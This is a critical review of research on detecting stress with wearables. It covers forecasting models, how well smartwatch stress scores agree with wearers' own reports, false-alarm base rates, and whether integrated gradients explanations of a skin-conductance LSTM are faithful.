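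Wang and colleagues write that their model, AdaptStress, beat all the others in every configuration, but its MAE was higher than Informer's in all twelve settings that looked more than one day ahead. In nine of those settings, AdaptStress's published MAE is also higher than its RMSE, which is impossible if both are calculated from the same errors, even after averaging over participants. Errors of 1 and 3, for instance, have an MAE of 2 and an RMSE of about 2.24. At least one of the two sets of results must therefore contain a mistake, and until someone corrects it, only the next-day result is worth discussing.

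The most useful comparison for that result would be a simple baseline, such as repeating today's score or always forecasting the person's average, but Wang and colleagues don't report one. Their pseudocode ends by calculating an error measure called MASE, which divides a model's error by that of a naive forecast, but they don't report its value.

The errors also apply to normalised scores, and Wang and colleagues do not explain how they normalised them, so we can't tell from the published numbers whether AdaptStress does better than always forecasting the average. If 0 to 1 represents the whole range in their data, 0 to 95, then an RMSE of 0.226 is about 21 points. The standard deviation of the scores is only 13.2 points, so always forecasting the overall average would do better. If they rescaled each person's scores separately, AdaptStress may well beat the average.

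For a selection of participants, Wang and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts rose and fell when the true scores did, and found agreement 77.4 percent of the time on average. Chance is higher than 50 percent here. If someone's daily scores were independent random draws, a person who knew today's score and always predicted a move back towards the median would get the direction of the next change right 75 percent of the time. The comparison isn't exact, because the study looked at changes between successive forecasts, but it shows why the 77.4 percent should also be compared with a baseline.

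### The same feature, opposite directions

Wang and colleagues used SHAP to find out which features mattered. SHAP divides a model's output among its inputs by replacing some inputs with values from other samples and measuring how much the output changes. The overall sleep score had the highest average importance, 1.1, followed by time in REM sleep at 0.5.

The first of these is slightly uncertain because the plot labels the top feature "SS", which stands for the sleep score in the text but the stress score in the feature table. It is probably the sleep score, since past stress does not seem to be among the inputs. If it were past stress, the finding would only be that a stressful week tends to continue.

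The importance of the two sleep features varies widely across participants, although Wang and colleagues call these features exceptionally consistent. The researchers measure consistency as average importance divided by its standard deviation, and the sleep features score 0.9 to 1.0. A score of 1 means that the standard deviation is as large as the average, so REM sleep, with an average importance of 0.5, could easily matter twice as much for one person as for another. Sleep is still more consistent than steps and distance, which score only 0.1 to 0.2.

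They also show that the same feature can push the forecast in opposite directions. More REM sleep lowered the forecast for participant 8 (−0.15) but raised it for participant 15, which they describe as a complete inversion. But the average effect for participant 15 was only +0.02, while the feature's importance was 0.85, so REM sleep must have raised some of that person's forecasts and lowered others by nearly as much. Part of the contrast may also come from differences between the networks rather than the people, because leaving out a different person each time produces a different trained network. One could check this by training each network several times and seeing whether the signs stay the same.

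An earlier 30-day study that Wang and colleagues cite is better evidence that people differ. Its models forecast the next day's mood, stress and health for 69 people, and the personalised versions had 13 to 22 percent lower errors than the general ones.

A link between sleep and Garmin's stress score could also come from how the watch measures them. The stress score uses heart data from the watch's optical sensor, and watches commonly use heart signals to estimate sleep stages too, so a loose strap or an irregular heartbeat could distort both. Studying how sleep relates to the stress people feel requires their own reports of that stress.

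### An hour of sleep among first-year students

Bloomfield, Fudolig and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting stress in first-year college students using sleep data from wearable devices*, studied 525 students at the University of Vermont in the autumn of 2022. The students wore an Oura ring, which records pulse, movement and temperature at the finger, and filled in the Perceived Stress Scale each week. The scale has ten questions about how uncontrollable and overloaded life feels, and scores run from 0 to 40. The average score was 15.85, and 64 percent of the surveys scored 14 or higher, which the researchers counted as moderate-to-high stress.

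Each additional hour of sleep per night was associated with a score 0.877 points lower in the same week, about an eighth of the standard deviation of 7.33 points. In the same model, students who did not identify as male scored 3.4 points higher than male students, a difference equivalent to nearly four hours of sleep per night.

The link sounds stronger when expressed in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An extra hour of sleep was associated with 38.3 percent lower odds of moderate-to-high stress. For a student with a 64 percent chance of scoring in that range, odds that much lower would mean a chance of about 52 percent. This difference is useful for comparing large groups, but far too small to tell whether a particular student is stressed.

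The heart and breathing measures had even weaker links to stress. A nightly HRV 10 milliseconds higher was associated with a stress score only 0.12 points lower. More than 80 percent of the variation in HRV, resting heart rate and breathing rate was between students, so these values mostly reflect who is wearing the ring. Sleep duration varied much more from week to week.

These students' data also provide a check on SaYoPillow's table. On average, they slept 7.4 hours, with a resting heart rate of 63 beats per minute and 15.6 breaths per minute. According to the table, their sleep indicates low stress and their heart rate medium stress, but their breathing is too slow for any of the five levels.

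Bloomfield and colleagues compared students' average sleep in a week with the stress they reported that same week, so their main analysis is not a forecast, despite the paper's title. *Importance of sleep data in predicting next day stress happiness and health* did predict how 144 students would rate their stress the next day, and sleep features made the predictions more accurate. The test was easier than real use because it included only the top and bottom 40 percent of ratings, and in real use nobody can tell in advance which days will fall in the middle.

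### Which way the link runs

When the ring records a short night in a week with a high stress score, either could have caused the other. A student may sleep less because she is worrying about an exam, or cope worse the next day because a noisy roommate kept her up. Something else could also affect both sleep and stress. Bloomfield and colleagues did not account for caffeine, alcohol, marijuana, medication, sleep disorders or physical activity, and they leave the question of cause open.

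In weeks when students slept an hour more than their own average, their stress was 0.9 points below their own average. Because this compares each student only with themselves, the link can't be explained just by anxious people tending to sleep less. The explanation must include something that changes over the semester, such as deadlines, illness or sleep itself.

Short sleep can precede stress without causing it. If someone sleeps too little on Monday night and is stressed on Tuesday, Tuesday's stress cannot have caused the short sleep, but an exam on Wednesday could have caused both. A model can still use short sleep to forecast stress, even without data about the exam. But if an app recommends going to bed earlier, the advice will reduce stress only if lack of sleep contributes to it.

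School breaks offer a partial test because they remove academic pressure from all students at once. Bloomfield and colleagues found significant differences in both sleep and stress around Thanksgiving and suggest studying breaks more closely. But students who go home also sleep in a different bed and have no early classes, so a break changes sleep directly as well as through stress. A randomised trial that improved only sleep, or treated only stress, would give a clearer answer. Bloomfield and colleagues knew of no large published trial of long-term stress treatment for students that had used continuous wearable data.

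Garmin's score may also rise after a short night even if the wearer is no more stressed, because lost sleep itself changes heart rate and HRV, the main signals used to calculate it. AdaptStress could learn to forecast that rise correctly, and sleep would then rank among its most important features.

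## Smartwatch stress scores compared with what wearers report

The value of AdaptStress's forecasts depends on how well Garmin's stress score matches what wearers feel. Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data*. Students in the Netherlands wore a Garmin Vivosmart 4 for three months and answered questions on their phones four times a day. For most of them, the score was almost unrelated to their answers.

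### Garmin's score

Firstbeat's algorithm for the score is proprietary, and Siepe and colleagues found that the company's white paper leaves out too much for anyone to reproduce the calculation. Outsiders can't tell whether the algorithm contains a neural network, so the study tests this product rather than deep networks in general.

The watch calculates a new score every three minutes. Garmin counts scores up to 25 as rest, 26 to 50 as low stress, 51 to 75 as medium and above 75 as high. The algorithm gives no score while the wearer is physically active, so a run shouldn't count as stress. *Factors Associated with Wearable-Derived Physiological Stress Indicators Among Clinical Nurses*, which used the same watch, warns that posture and time of day may still affect the score.

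About 57 percent of the students' scores were between 0 and 25, and noticeably many were exactly 25, the highest score that still counts as rest. Siepe and colleagues speculate that this is because Garmin wants to avoid telling people too often that they are stressed. If the algorithm does lower borderline values to 25, researchers receive data in which some mild stress is already recorded as rest.

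### Three months of questions

Siepe and colleagues started with 1,193 students, about 81 percent of them women, with an average age of 22.5. The study had excluded people with moderate or severe depression and several other mental health problems. After dropping students with less than a quarter of the possible data, they analyzed tiredness in 781 students, stress in 730 and sleep in 709.

Participants rated "I feel stressed right now" from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much). Siepe and colleagues compared each answer with the watch's average score from 15 minutes before the prompt to 15 minutes after it. They used a linear mixed-effects model, which estimates an average relationship and also lets each person deviate from it:

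score = β₀ + β₁(x − x̄) + β₂x̄ + β₃d + u₀ + u₁(x − x̄) + e

Here x is the student's answer at that moment, x̄ is the same student's average answer and d is the time of day. If a student who usually answers 2 answers 5 before an exam, x − x̄ is 3. β₁ is the average change in the watch's score for each point of that difference. Each student has their own u₀ and u₁. u₀ accounts for a student whose scores are generally high or low, and u₁ for one whose answers and scores have a stronger, weaker or reversed link. The remaining error is e.

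The same model, with small changes, was also used for tiredness and sleep. The watch's measure for tiredness was "body battery", Garmin's estimate of the wearer's remaining energy.

| Student's answer (1–7) | Watch's measure | Change per point | Standardised change | Spread of the change between students (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I feel stressed right now" | Stress score, 0–100 | +0.49 | 0.026 | 1.29 |
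| "I feel tired right now" | Body battery, 0–100 | −1.55 | −0.082 | 1.62 |
| "Last night, I slept well" | Hours of sleep | +0.33 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

The six-point difference between answering "not at all" and "very much" stressed corresponds to about 3 points on the watch's 100-point scale. The score varied far more with the time of day. For the same answer, a student's score was nearly 19 points higher at the midday prompt than at the morning prompt, and almost 23 points higher in the evening. Some students were probably still in bed in the minutes before the morning prompt. With time of day left out, the students' answers explained about 0.1 percent of the variation in the score. Eiko Fried, one of the researchers, called the correlation "basically zero" in an interview quoted in Gizmodo's *New Study Finds Smartwatches Aren’t That Good at Measuring Stress*.

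Careless answers are less likely to explain the weak link between stress scores and reported stress, because the same students with the same watches showed a link ten times as strong for sleep. That link was stronger even though the students rated how well they had slept and the watches measured how long. But sleep is also easier to detect, since the watch only has to find one long quiet stretch each night.

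### Differences between students

An average near zero could result from strong links in opposite directions. The model assumes that individual links follow a normal distribution. With an average of 0.49 and a standard deviation of 1.29, about 35 percent of students would have a negative link, meaning their score would tend to fall when they felt more stressed. By the same calculation, the link would be reversed for about 17 percent of students for tiredness and 6 percent for sleep.

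The link between the watch's scores and reported stress is also weak within individual students. A typical student's answers varied by 1.18 points and the watch's scores by 21.66. If these figures are used to standardise the links, about 95 percent of them would lie between −0.11 and 0.17, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A company therefore could not fix the score just by working out whether it rises or falls with each wearer's reported stress.

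*Using sensors to monitor and predict momentary feelings* also found that the same sensor signal can mean different things for different people and in different situations. Models fitted to one person did significantly better than models based on group patterns. The personal models combined several kinds of sensor data, which provide more information than a single finished score.

### Choices that could have changed the result

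It isn't obvious how many minutes of watch data to compare with a question about "right now", so Siepe and colleagues repeated the analysis with averages over 15 minutes to four hours, taken before, around or after the prompt. In these 15 versions, the change per point ranged from 0.17 to 0.67. Using the highest scores in each period instead of the average raised the mean result only from 0.46 to 0.59.

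Random noise can't easily explain the result either. A standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities (the share of each measure's variation that isn't noise). If half the variation in both the answers and the scores were noise, the observed correlation of 0.026 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.052. If three-quarters were noise, the true correlation would still be only about 0.10.

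A bigger problem could be that the students had little stress to report. They had agreed to three months of surveys, and their average answer was 2.4 out of 7. A watch might detect a panic attack but miss the difference between a 2 and a 3. The analysis was also exploratory and not preregistered.

The link between the watches' stress scores and the stress wearers reported was weaker in the two groups who took part in summer, and zero in the first of them, while the links for tiredness and sleep were stronger in both. Temperature could be involved, but Siepe and colleagues know of no research that would settle whether it is.

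### A score that rises with enthusiasm

In *Are you stressed or just excited?*, van der Mee and colleagues followed 95 healthy students in the Netherlands, 80 of them women, for 28 days and asked about their mood five times a day. Garmin's stress score was associated with positive moods of high and moderate intensity, but not with negative moods. The calmer or more relaxed the students felt, the lower their average score, and there was a trend towards higher scores when they felt enthusiastic.

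The score does seem to reflect something about how people feel, but van der Mee and colleagues call the name "Stress Score" incorrect and misleading. Van der Mee told VU Amsterdam that legislators should act and that a more neutral term should replace "stress".

The lack of a link with negative mood is odd, though, because fear and anger activate the body at least as much as enthusiasm does, so a good measure of arousal should rise with all three. One possible reason is that healthy students rarely felt intensely bad when prompted, which would leave little data for detecting a link.

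Another possible reason is that the algorithm relies on HRV, which mostly tracks the parasympathetic system. Van der Mee (2023) explains in *Psychophysiology in the digital age* that the sympathetic system can vary independently of the parasympathetic one, and that heart rate responds to both. If an angry email activates the sympathetic system but barely changes parasympathetic activity, heart rate will rise, but a score based mainly on HRV may hardly change.

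In *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements*, Rosenbach, Itzkovitch and colleagues (2025) tested Garmin's stress score in a laboratory. After a pilot with 29 people, they preregistered their plan and had 60 people rest and do mentally stressful tasks while wearing a Garmin Vivosmart 4 and a Polar H10 chest strap, which records ECG. The score differed significantly between stress and rest. It also correlated with heart rate and RMSSD from the chest strap, so the watch was detecting real changes in the heart.

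Heart rate, however, had the strongest association with the stress participants reported, while Garmin's score had only marginal predictive value. This fits the idea that a score based largely on HRV misses part of the stress response. The extra processing also made the signal less useful for this purpose than a plain count of heartbeats. An earlier abstract of the study, *Assessing Garmin's Stress Level Score Against Heart Rate Variability Measurements*, compared the score only with heart signals and concluded that it was "indicative of mental stress". That conclusion looks much weaker when participants' own reports are included.

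### Does the watch fail, or do the answers measure something else?

The Leiden result could mean that the watch measures stress badly, because the sensor is noisy or the algorithm discards useful information. It could also mean that the watch measures bodily arousal reasonably well, but people asked about stress describe something else, such as feeling overloaded or worrying about money. A better sensor would help only in the first case.

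Siepe and colleagues consider both possible. For the second, they cite a study by Guan and colleagues in which Garmin's stress score and heart rate stayed elevated for some time after a vaccination, even in people who reported no side effects. Their bodies were reacting, but they may not have felt stressed.

The laboratory study also supports the second reading, since the score followed the ECG. But people in a laboratory sit still with a well-fitted watch, and the score might track heart activity less closely when they are cycling or at a party. Neither reading explains all the results. Plain heart rate performed better than the score, which suggests a weakness in the algorithm, but the score's link with positive mood suggests a mismatch between arousal and stress.

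To tell these explanations apart, researchers could have people wear an ECG strap and the watch together in daily life. If the score disagreed with the ECG, the problem would be the watch's measurements. If it agreed with the ECG but still didn't follow felt stress, that would support the second explanation. Researchers would also need a measure of the sympathetic system, such as EDA or the pre-ejection period, which is the delay between the heart's electrical signal and the opening of the aortic valve. Only the sympathetic system controls how strongly the heart contracts, and a stronger contraction shortens this delay.

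The questions wearers are asked also need to change. "How stressed are you?" mixes arousal with unpleasantness, so researchers could ask about each separately. If a score rose with arousal, whether pleasant or not, it would be measuring arousal, and calling it a stress score would be misleading. If it followed neither arousal nor unpleasantness, it would not be a working measure of arousal or stress.

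A known stressor would provide a third point of comparison. *Detecting Prolonged Stress in Real Life Using Wearable Biosensors* compared an exam week with an ordinary week and measured students' appraisal of events, their mood and their bodily reactions separately. Average arousal fell in the exam week, which neither reading easily explains. Perhaps it fell because students sat studying instead of cycling to lectures and going out at night. If so, a device that measured arousal accurately would still misidentify the more stressful week.

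### Models tested outside the laboratory

The Garmin studies leave open whether a model trained on daily-life data could do better. *Stress Monitoring in Healthcare* (2025) reports a macro F1 of 93.7 percent for nurses at work. Its system combines a random forest, boosted trees and a small neural network. The dataset has 11.5 million rows, but they come from only 15 nurses, so it has few examples of how people differ.

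The study's conclusion describes validation over time, which tests a model on later data but not necessarily on new people, so the 93.7 percent figure may not apply to nurses other than the 15 studied. Performance also fell by 8 percent a month, so the system would need regular recalibration. In use, it produced 6.2 false alerts per 12-hour shift, and discomfort from the wristband caused compliance problems.

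In *Human Heterogeneity Invariant Stress Sensing*, Xiao, Sharma and colleagues (2025) designed a neural network to work on people who weren't in its training data. They prune the network separately for each person in the training data, removing connections that contribute little, and keep only the connections that the pruned networks share. This should remove a connection that helps only with one person who sweats heavily. They also train the network on graded labels instead of yes-or-no ones to reduce overfitting.

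Xiao and colleagues trained their method on healthy volunteers in a laboratory and tested it on other groups, including people treated for opioid addiction, whose medication changes heart rate and sweating. They also used two field datasets, one from nurses at work and one from two people with opioid addiction who wore a wristband day and night for five days. On both, the method did better than the methods they compared it with. This is encouraging for its use on new people, but it may still not be accurate enough to use, and two people are too few to estimate how well it would work on others.

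Google's larger study of its Fitbit algorithm, *Passive Measurement of Autonomic Arousal in Real-World Settings* (Abdel-Ghaffar, Galatzer-Levy and colleagues, 2025), followed 87 Google employees through a week of daily life and reported an accuracy of 0.85 for perceived stress. The algorithm combines models that use heart rate, HRV, EDA and skin temperature, with features computed from 31-minute windows. Although it is not an end-to-end network like those in the earlier sections, its developers had to solve problems that any such network would face.

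Hand washing wets the electrodes, which looks like a burst of sweat in the signal. The algorithm removes minutes in which electrodermal activity (EDA) rises while the watch's pressure sensor readings vary strongly. A loose strap makes the signal drop and then jump back, so the algorithm also discards any minute in which the watch has no skin contact for at least half of the minute, plus the next five minutes. A separate model detects exercise from movement.

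The 0.85 needs careful interpretation because the sensors helped determine which moments were labelled. Participants got five to seven questions a day, some of them triggered when an older heart-rate algorithm detected possible stress. Each night, a program also identified rises in EDA and prompted participants to say whether the cause had been heat or exertion, humidity, stress or something unknown. These methods find many moments when the body reacts, but fewer when someone feels terrible and the signals stay flat, which are the moments a Garmin wearer's score would miss.

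The algorithm also used each person's average over the whole week, which a new wearer doesn't have yet. The accuracy of 0.85 means little without knowing what share of the labels were "not stressed".

Forty-five of the participants also took an online version of the Trier Social Stress Test. Models did better when the labels came from the phases of the test than when researchers marked the minutes with visible bodily reactions. But according to Abdel-Ghaffar and colleagues, the models trained on phases had learned shifts in the signals' level between phases, not the course of a stress response. This is direct evidence for the problem suspected in the WESAD networks. Marking minutes by eye also has a drawback, because a model can then score well by matching how the researchers read the signals, whatever the participants felt.

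### How often an alarm is right

Suppose a watch detects stress with 85 percent sensitivity and 85 percent specificity, and the wearer is stressed in 5 percent of the time windows it scores. In 1,000 windows, the wearer is stressed in 50, and the watch detects 42.5 of those on average. It also gives false alarms for 15 percent of the 950 calm windows, or 142.5. Only 23 percent of the 185 alarms are therefore correct.

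The general formula, with p for the share of stressed windows, is:

share of alarms that are right = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

Stress makes up 30 percent of the time in WESAD, so 71 percent of the same detector's alarms would be correct there, with the same network, sensor and people. The difference in how common stress is can therefore explain a drop from 71 to 23 percent, even if the detector transfers well between datasets. If it transfers poorly, the drop would be larger.

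A 16-hour day has 192 five-minute windows. Over that day, the 85 percent detector would give the wearer about 36 alarms, 27 of them false. Its "calm" labels are more reliable than its alarms. More than 99 percent of them are correct, though 95 percent of all windows are calm anyway.

For half of the alarms to be correct, specificity would have to rise to about 95.5 percent at the same sensitivity. For nine in ten to be correct, it would have to rise to 99.5 percent. A designer can increase specificity by raising the alarm threshold, but the watch then misses more stress.

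Another option is to wait for two alarms in a row. If errors in neighbouring windows were independent, and stress always lasted through both windows, 63 percent of these double alarms would be right. Independence is plausible for errors caused by brief sensor faults, so waiting would remove those false alarms. It would not remove false alarms caused by lasting excitement, such as a football match that can keep a happy fan's heart racing for two hours, because the same error would recur in the next window.

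Universiteit Leiden's *Does your smartwatch say you're stressed?* (2025) reported that when watches in the Leiden study indicated stress, their owners rarely said they felt it. If stress is present in only 5 percent of windows, the same would be true of the detector in this example, even though it appears to be far better than Garmin's score. The near-zero link between the score and reported stress within each student is stronger evidence against the score, because a detector with 85 percent sensitivity and specificity would produce a correlation of about 0.4 under the same conditions.

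## Explaining a recurrent network's decisions with integrated gradients

Someone whose watch gives frequent stress alarms, most of them false, may want to know what set off a particular one. Attribution methods are meant to show this by giving each input a number for how much it moved the model's output. In *An Explainable Deep Learning Approach for Stress Detection in Wearable Sensor Measurements*, Moser, Ehrhart and Resch (2024) applied one such method, integrated gradients, to a recurrent network that detects stress from a wristband. They concluded that the network relies on the same features of skin conductance as human experts. The network is small and no longer new, but researchers still draw the same kind of conclusion about much larger models.

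### Ten blasts of an air horn

Moser and colleagues recorded 28 volunteers at the University of Salzburg between 2018 and 2022. Each wore an Empatica E4 for one session of 15 to 22 minutes. After a short rest, they heard an air horn ten times, at random intervals of 52 to 125 seconds.

Each blast is labelled a "moment of stress" based on when the horn sounded, not on how the participant felt. People may get used to the noise. In one participant's recording, only four of the ten blasts produced a visible response. Since a startling noise can trigger a phasic response even in calm people, the network detects something closer to startle than to stress in the everyday sense.

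The inputs are skin temperature and the phasic part of EDA. Moser and colleagues filtered both signals, reduced them to one value per second, z-scored them and cut them into 16-second windows. Each window contains 32 numbers and is long enough to cover the delay after a blast, the rise in skin conductance and the recovery.

### How the network remembers a rise

The network is an LSTM, so it reads the window one second at a time. Each of its units keeps a memory value, c, and produces an output, h. Three gates control them, and each gate is a number between 0 and 1:

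gate = σ(W·x + R·h_previous + b)

Here x holds the two new sensor values, h_previous holds the units' outputs from the second before, and σ is the sigmoid function. Every gate has its own weights W and R and its own bias b. The unit then updates its memory and output:

c = f × c_previous + i × z

h = o × tanh(c)

The forget gate f sets how much of the old memory stays, the input gate i sets how much of the new candidate value z is added to it, and the output gate o sets how much of the memory the rest of the network receives. The tanh function maps the memory to values between −1 and 1.

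Suppose a unit's memory is 0 when skin conductance jumps. With an input gate of i = 0.9 and a candidate value of z = 0.8, the memory becomes 0.72. If the forget gate f then stays at 0.95 and nothing new enters, 0.43 is left after ten seconds, compared with less than 0.001 if f stays at 0.5. Because the gates depend on the incoming signal, training can produce a unit that keeps a rise in memory until the signal starts to fall. After the last second, a sigmoid layer turns the units' outputs into a single stress score.

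### Artificial stress responses

Eighteen people with ten blasts each give only 180 moments of stress for training. Moser and colleagues therefore added artificial examples from a conditional generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN has two networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into a signal, and the discriminator learns to distinguish these signals from real recordings. In a conditional GAN, both networks also receive a label, so the generator can be set to produce a stressed window. Moser and colleagues also made altered copies of real stress responses by adding noise and changing their height.

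A GAN may memorise its training examples or produce only a few kinds of response. To reduce this risk, Moser and colleagues used a Deep Generative Ensemble: they generated several artificial datasets from different random starting points, trained a classifier with each, and averaged the classifiers' outputs. If five classifiers give 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, the average is 0.6, which counts as stress at a threshold of 0.5. Their final model also averages over several LSTMs.

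The paper doesn't specify whether the generator learned only from the training participants. If it also learned from the test participants, some of their data leaked into training.

### Small gains over expert rules

Moser and colleagues compared the network with their own earlier rule-based system, which looks for skin responses that match expert knowledge. They repeated the test three times, each time drawing ten participants at random for testing and training on the other 18. They counted a detection as correct if it fell between two seconds before and six seconds after a blast.

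The table shows averages over the three rounds. The last two columns convert the published scores into counts, using the 100 blasts in each round. Recall is another name for sensitivity.

| Method | Recall | Precision | Blasts detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert rules | 73.3% | 32.3% | 73 | 154 |
| LSTM, no artificial data | 63.3% | 40.5% | 63 | 93 |
| LSTM, artificial data | 76.3% | 36.2% | 76 | 135 |
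| Same, several LSTMs | 73.7% | 38.4% | 74 | 119 |

The abstract reports gains over the rules of 3 percentage points in recall and 7.18 in precision. The gain in recall comes from the version without the extra LSTMs. The final model detects almost exactly as many blasts as the rules do, and its advantage is fewer false alarms. The 7.18 points assume a precision of 28.72 percent for the rules, but the three published values for the rules average 32.3 percent. Using that average, the gain is about 4 points, or 6 for the final model. The paper's conclusion gives 3.6.

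Adding the artificial data helped the LSTM less than the higher recall suggests. The LSTM detected 13 more blasts but raised 42 more false alarms, and its F1, calculated from the averages in the table, stayed at 0.49. Lowering the alarm threshold might have had a similar effect without a GAN.

All the methods are about 98 percent accurate, but judging by the published scores, a detector that never reported stress would reach nearly 99 percent because blasts are so rare.

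Moser and colleagues attribute the false alarms to skin responses between the blasts, caused by other stressors or a loose wristband. They want to use the system to find stressful places in cities, so they preferred false alarms to missed stress.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* because a simpler measure of an input's importance, the gradient, can miss inputs that matter. The gradient is the rate at which the model's output changes when the input rises slightly, and a network's output often levels off. Suppose a function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x would be rated unimportant even though the output depends entirely on it. The same can happen when a stress network's output is already close to 1.

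Integrated gradients therefore adds up the gradients along a straight line from a reference input, called the baseline, to the actual input:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

F is the model, x the input and x′ the baseline. As α goes from 0 to 1, the point where the gradient is taken moves from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average gradient with respect to xᵢ along this path, and the formula multiplies it by the difference between xᵢ and its baseline value.

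For F = x₁ × x₂, the line from the baseline (0, 0) to the input (2, 3) consists of the points (2α, 3α), with α running from 0 to 1. The gradient for x₁ is x₂, which is 3α on the line and averages 1.5. Since x₁ changes by 2, its attribution is 2 × 1.5 = 3. The gradient for x₂ is x₁, which averages 1, and x₂ changes by 3, so its attribution is also 3. The two attributions add up to the output, 6.

The attributions always add up to the network's output for the input minus its output for the baseline, a property called completeness. If a network gives 0.9 for a window and 0.1 for the baseline, the attributions of the window's 32 numbers add up to 0.8. A program approximates the integral by calculating the gradient at 20 to 300 points on the line between the baseline and the input.

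A different baseline gives different attributions, even though the model and input are the same:

| Baseline | Output there | x₁ receives | x₂ receives | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

In the last row, the baseline for x₁ equals its actual value, so x₁ doesn't change along the path and receives zero attribution. The output at this baseline is zero, as it is at (0, 0), so checking the output isn't enough to choose between the two baselines.

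Integrated gradients isn't the only reasonable way to divide credit among inputs. For a function that returns the smaller of its two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and input values of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while the Shapley method, on which SHAP is based, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues write that preferring one of these results seems somewhat subjective.

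### What "no signal" means for skin conductance

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline for which the output is near zero, such as a black picture for an image classifier. Moser and colleagues used a window of zeros, and what that represents depends on how they prepared the data. They filtered out the slow tonic level before z-scoring, so zero is close to a flat stretch without any phasic response, which is a sensible baseline. If they had kept the tonic level, zero would have been the person's average for the session, including the reactions to ten blasts. In raw units, zero microsiemens would mean that nobody was wearing the wristband.

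Other medical data raise the same question. *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples* (2021) notes that it makes little sense to define a prostate cancer patient whose features contain no information, and uses the average patient instead. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) sets a stricter standard, under which the baseline should produce a neutral output, look like a realistic example and stay close to the actual input. For skin conductance, a suitable baseline might be the same window with its response removed and its ordinary noise left in. Moser and colleagues don't report the network's output for a window of zeros, so readers can't check whether that output is neutral.

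One could also use a real calm recording as the baseline, but then timing becomes a problem. *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (2026) discusses this for electrocardiograms, where the beats in the baseline have to line up with those in the input. Similarly, a calm skin conductance window may contain a small response at a different second from the one in the input. Trying more than one baseline is a simple precaution. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) ran integrated gradients on brain recordings with both zeros and random noise as baselines to see how stable the results were.

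The explanation also depends on the points between the baseline and the input. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, object that a zero baseline shrinks the whole signal at once, which can produce inputs unlike anything in the training data. This is probably a smaller problem for skin conductance, where a response at half its height still looks like a response. Their other objection, that every second shrinks by the same proportion, does apply to skin conductance, because the method never tests a rise without the recovery that normally follows it. Their version keeps randomly chosen segments at their real values while it shrinks the rest.

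### An overlap with the textbooks

The expert rules use the delay between a stressor and the start of the response, the time the response takes to peak, and the recovery time. Moser and colleagues averaged the attributions over all stressed test windows and found the highest values during the rise and the recovery. They describe this as a strong overlap with the literature.

The delay did not stand out in the attributions, and it could hardly have done so with this baseline. Skin conductance is nearly flat during the delay, so x_i − x′_i and the attribution are both close to zero, regardless of what the network has learned about those seconds.

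Skin temperature received little attribution early in the window and some negative values towards the end. A separate experiment also suggests that temperature matters little. When Moser and colleagues trained the LSTM on EDA alone, recall fell by less than 3 points, mostly in one of the three rounds, and precision barely changed. However, they trained a new network for this experiment, so it doesn't directly test the explanation of the original one.

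The overlap makes the explanation plausible, because it looks right to someone who knows the physiology. The explanation is faithful only if it reflects what the network used, and it can look right even if the network learned something much cruder. For example, a model might just add up the EDA values in a window, each multiplied by 0.1. If the values are 0, 0, 1, 4, 2 and 1, the attributions are 0, 0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. A plot of these attributions is a smaller copy of the signal, with the rise and the recovery highlighted. Yet the model doesn't use the shape of the response, since it would give the same output if the values were in random order.

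The attributions in this example are correct, since the high values did raise the output most, but they don't show that the model detects how quickly a response rises or recovers. High values could also explain the pattern in Moser and colleagues' plot. That plot comes from one selected member of the ensemble, so the other members may have learned something different.

In *Beyond Local Inspection*, Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026) show how strongly the height of a signal can affect such plots. They trained four networks, each to recognise a different heart condition in an ECG, and applied 13 attribution methods. Clinical guidelines specify which part of the heartbeat a doctor should examine for each condition, so Gumpfer and colleagues could measure how much of the attribution fell on that part.

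| Condition | Where doctors look | Integrated gradients | Adapted method | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atrioventricular block | Low, flat part | 28.1% | 71.4% | 34.0% |
| Ischaemia (poor blood supply) | Low, flat part | 29.0% | 63.8% | 38.1% |
| Right bundle branch block | Tall peaks | 96.2% | 87.0% | 31.9% |
| Left bundle branch block | Tall peaks | 80.6% | 75.3% | 31.9% |

Integrated gradients did very well when the relevant part of the signal was high and worse than random when it was low. Its attributions had an average correlation of 0.69 with the signal's height, the highest of the 13 methods. The adapted method in the table, layer-wise relevance propagation, uses only the sign of each input value and did better than random in all four conditions.

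Gumpfer and colleagues make clear that this too is a test of plausibility. The ischaemia network may have used the tall peaks, in which case integrated gradients was right about it. But the correlation with height was between 0.62 and 0.73 for all four networks, although they had learned different tasks, so the method is the more likely cause. Skin conductance responses are also the tallest part of their windows, so a study that tested integrated gradients only on such signals would probably find a good match with the textbooks every time.

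### Deleting inputs and scrambling weights

The usual way to test faithfulness is to change the inputs with the highest attributions and measure how much the output changes. *EEG-Xplain* (2026) does this for models of brain signals by masking the top-ranked inputs one after another. If the ranking is right, the output should drop faster than it does when inputs are masked at random. For the Salzburg network, a researcher could flatten the four seconds with the highest attributions and compare the result with flattening four random seconds. A better comparison would be to flatten the four seconds where the signal is highest, because this would show whether the attributions reflect anything beyond the signal's height. Moser and colleagues report no test of this kind.

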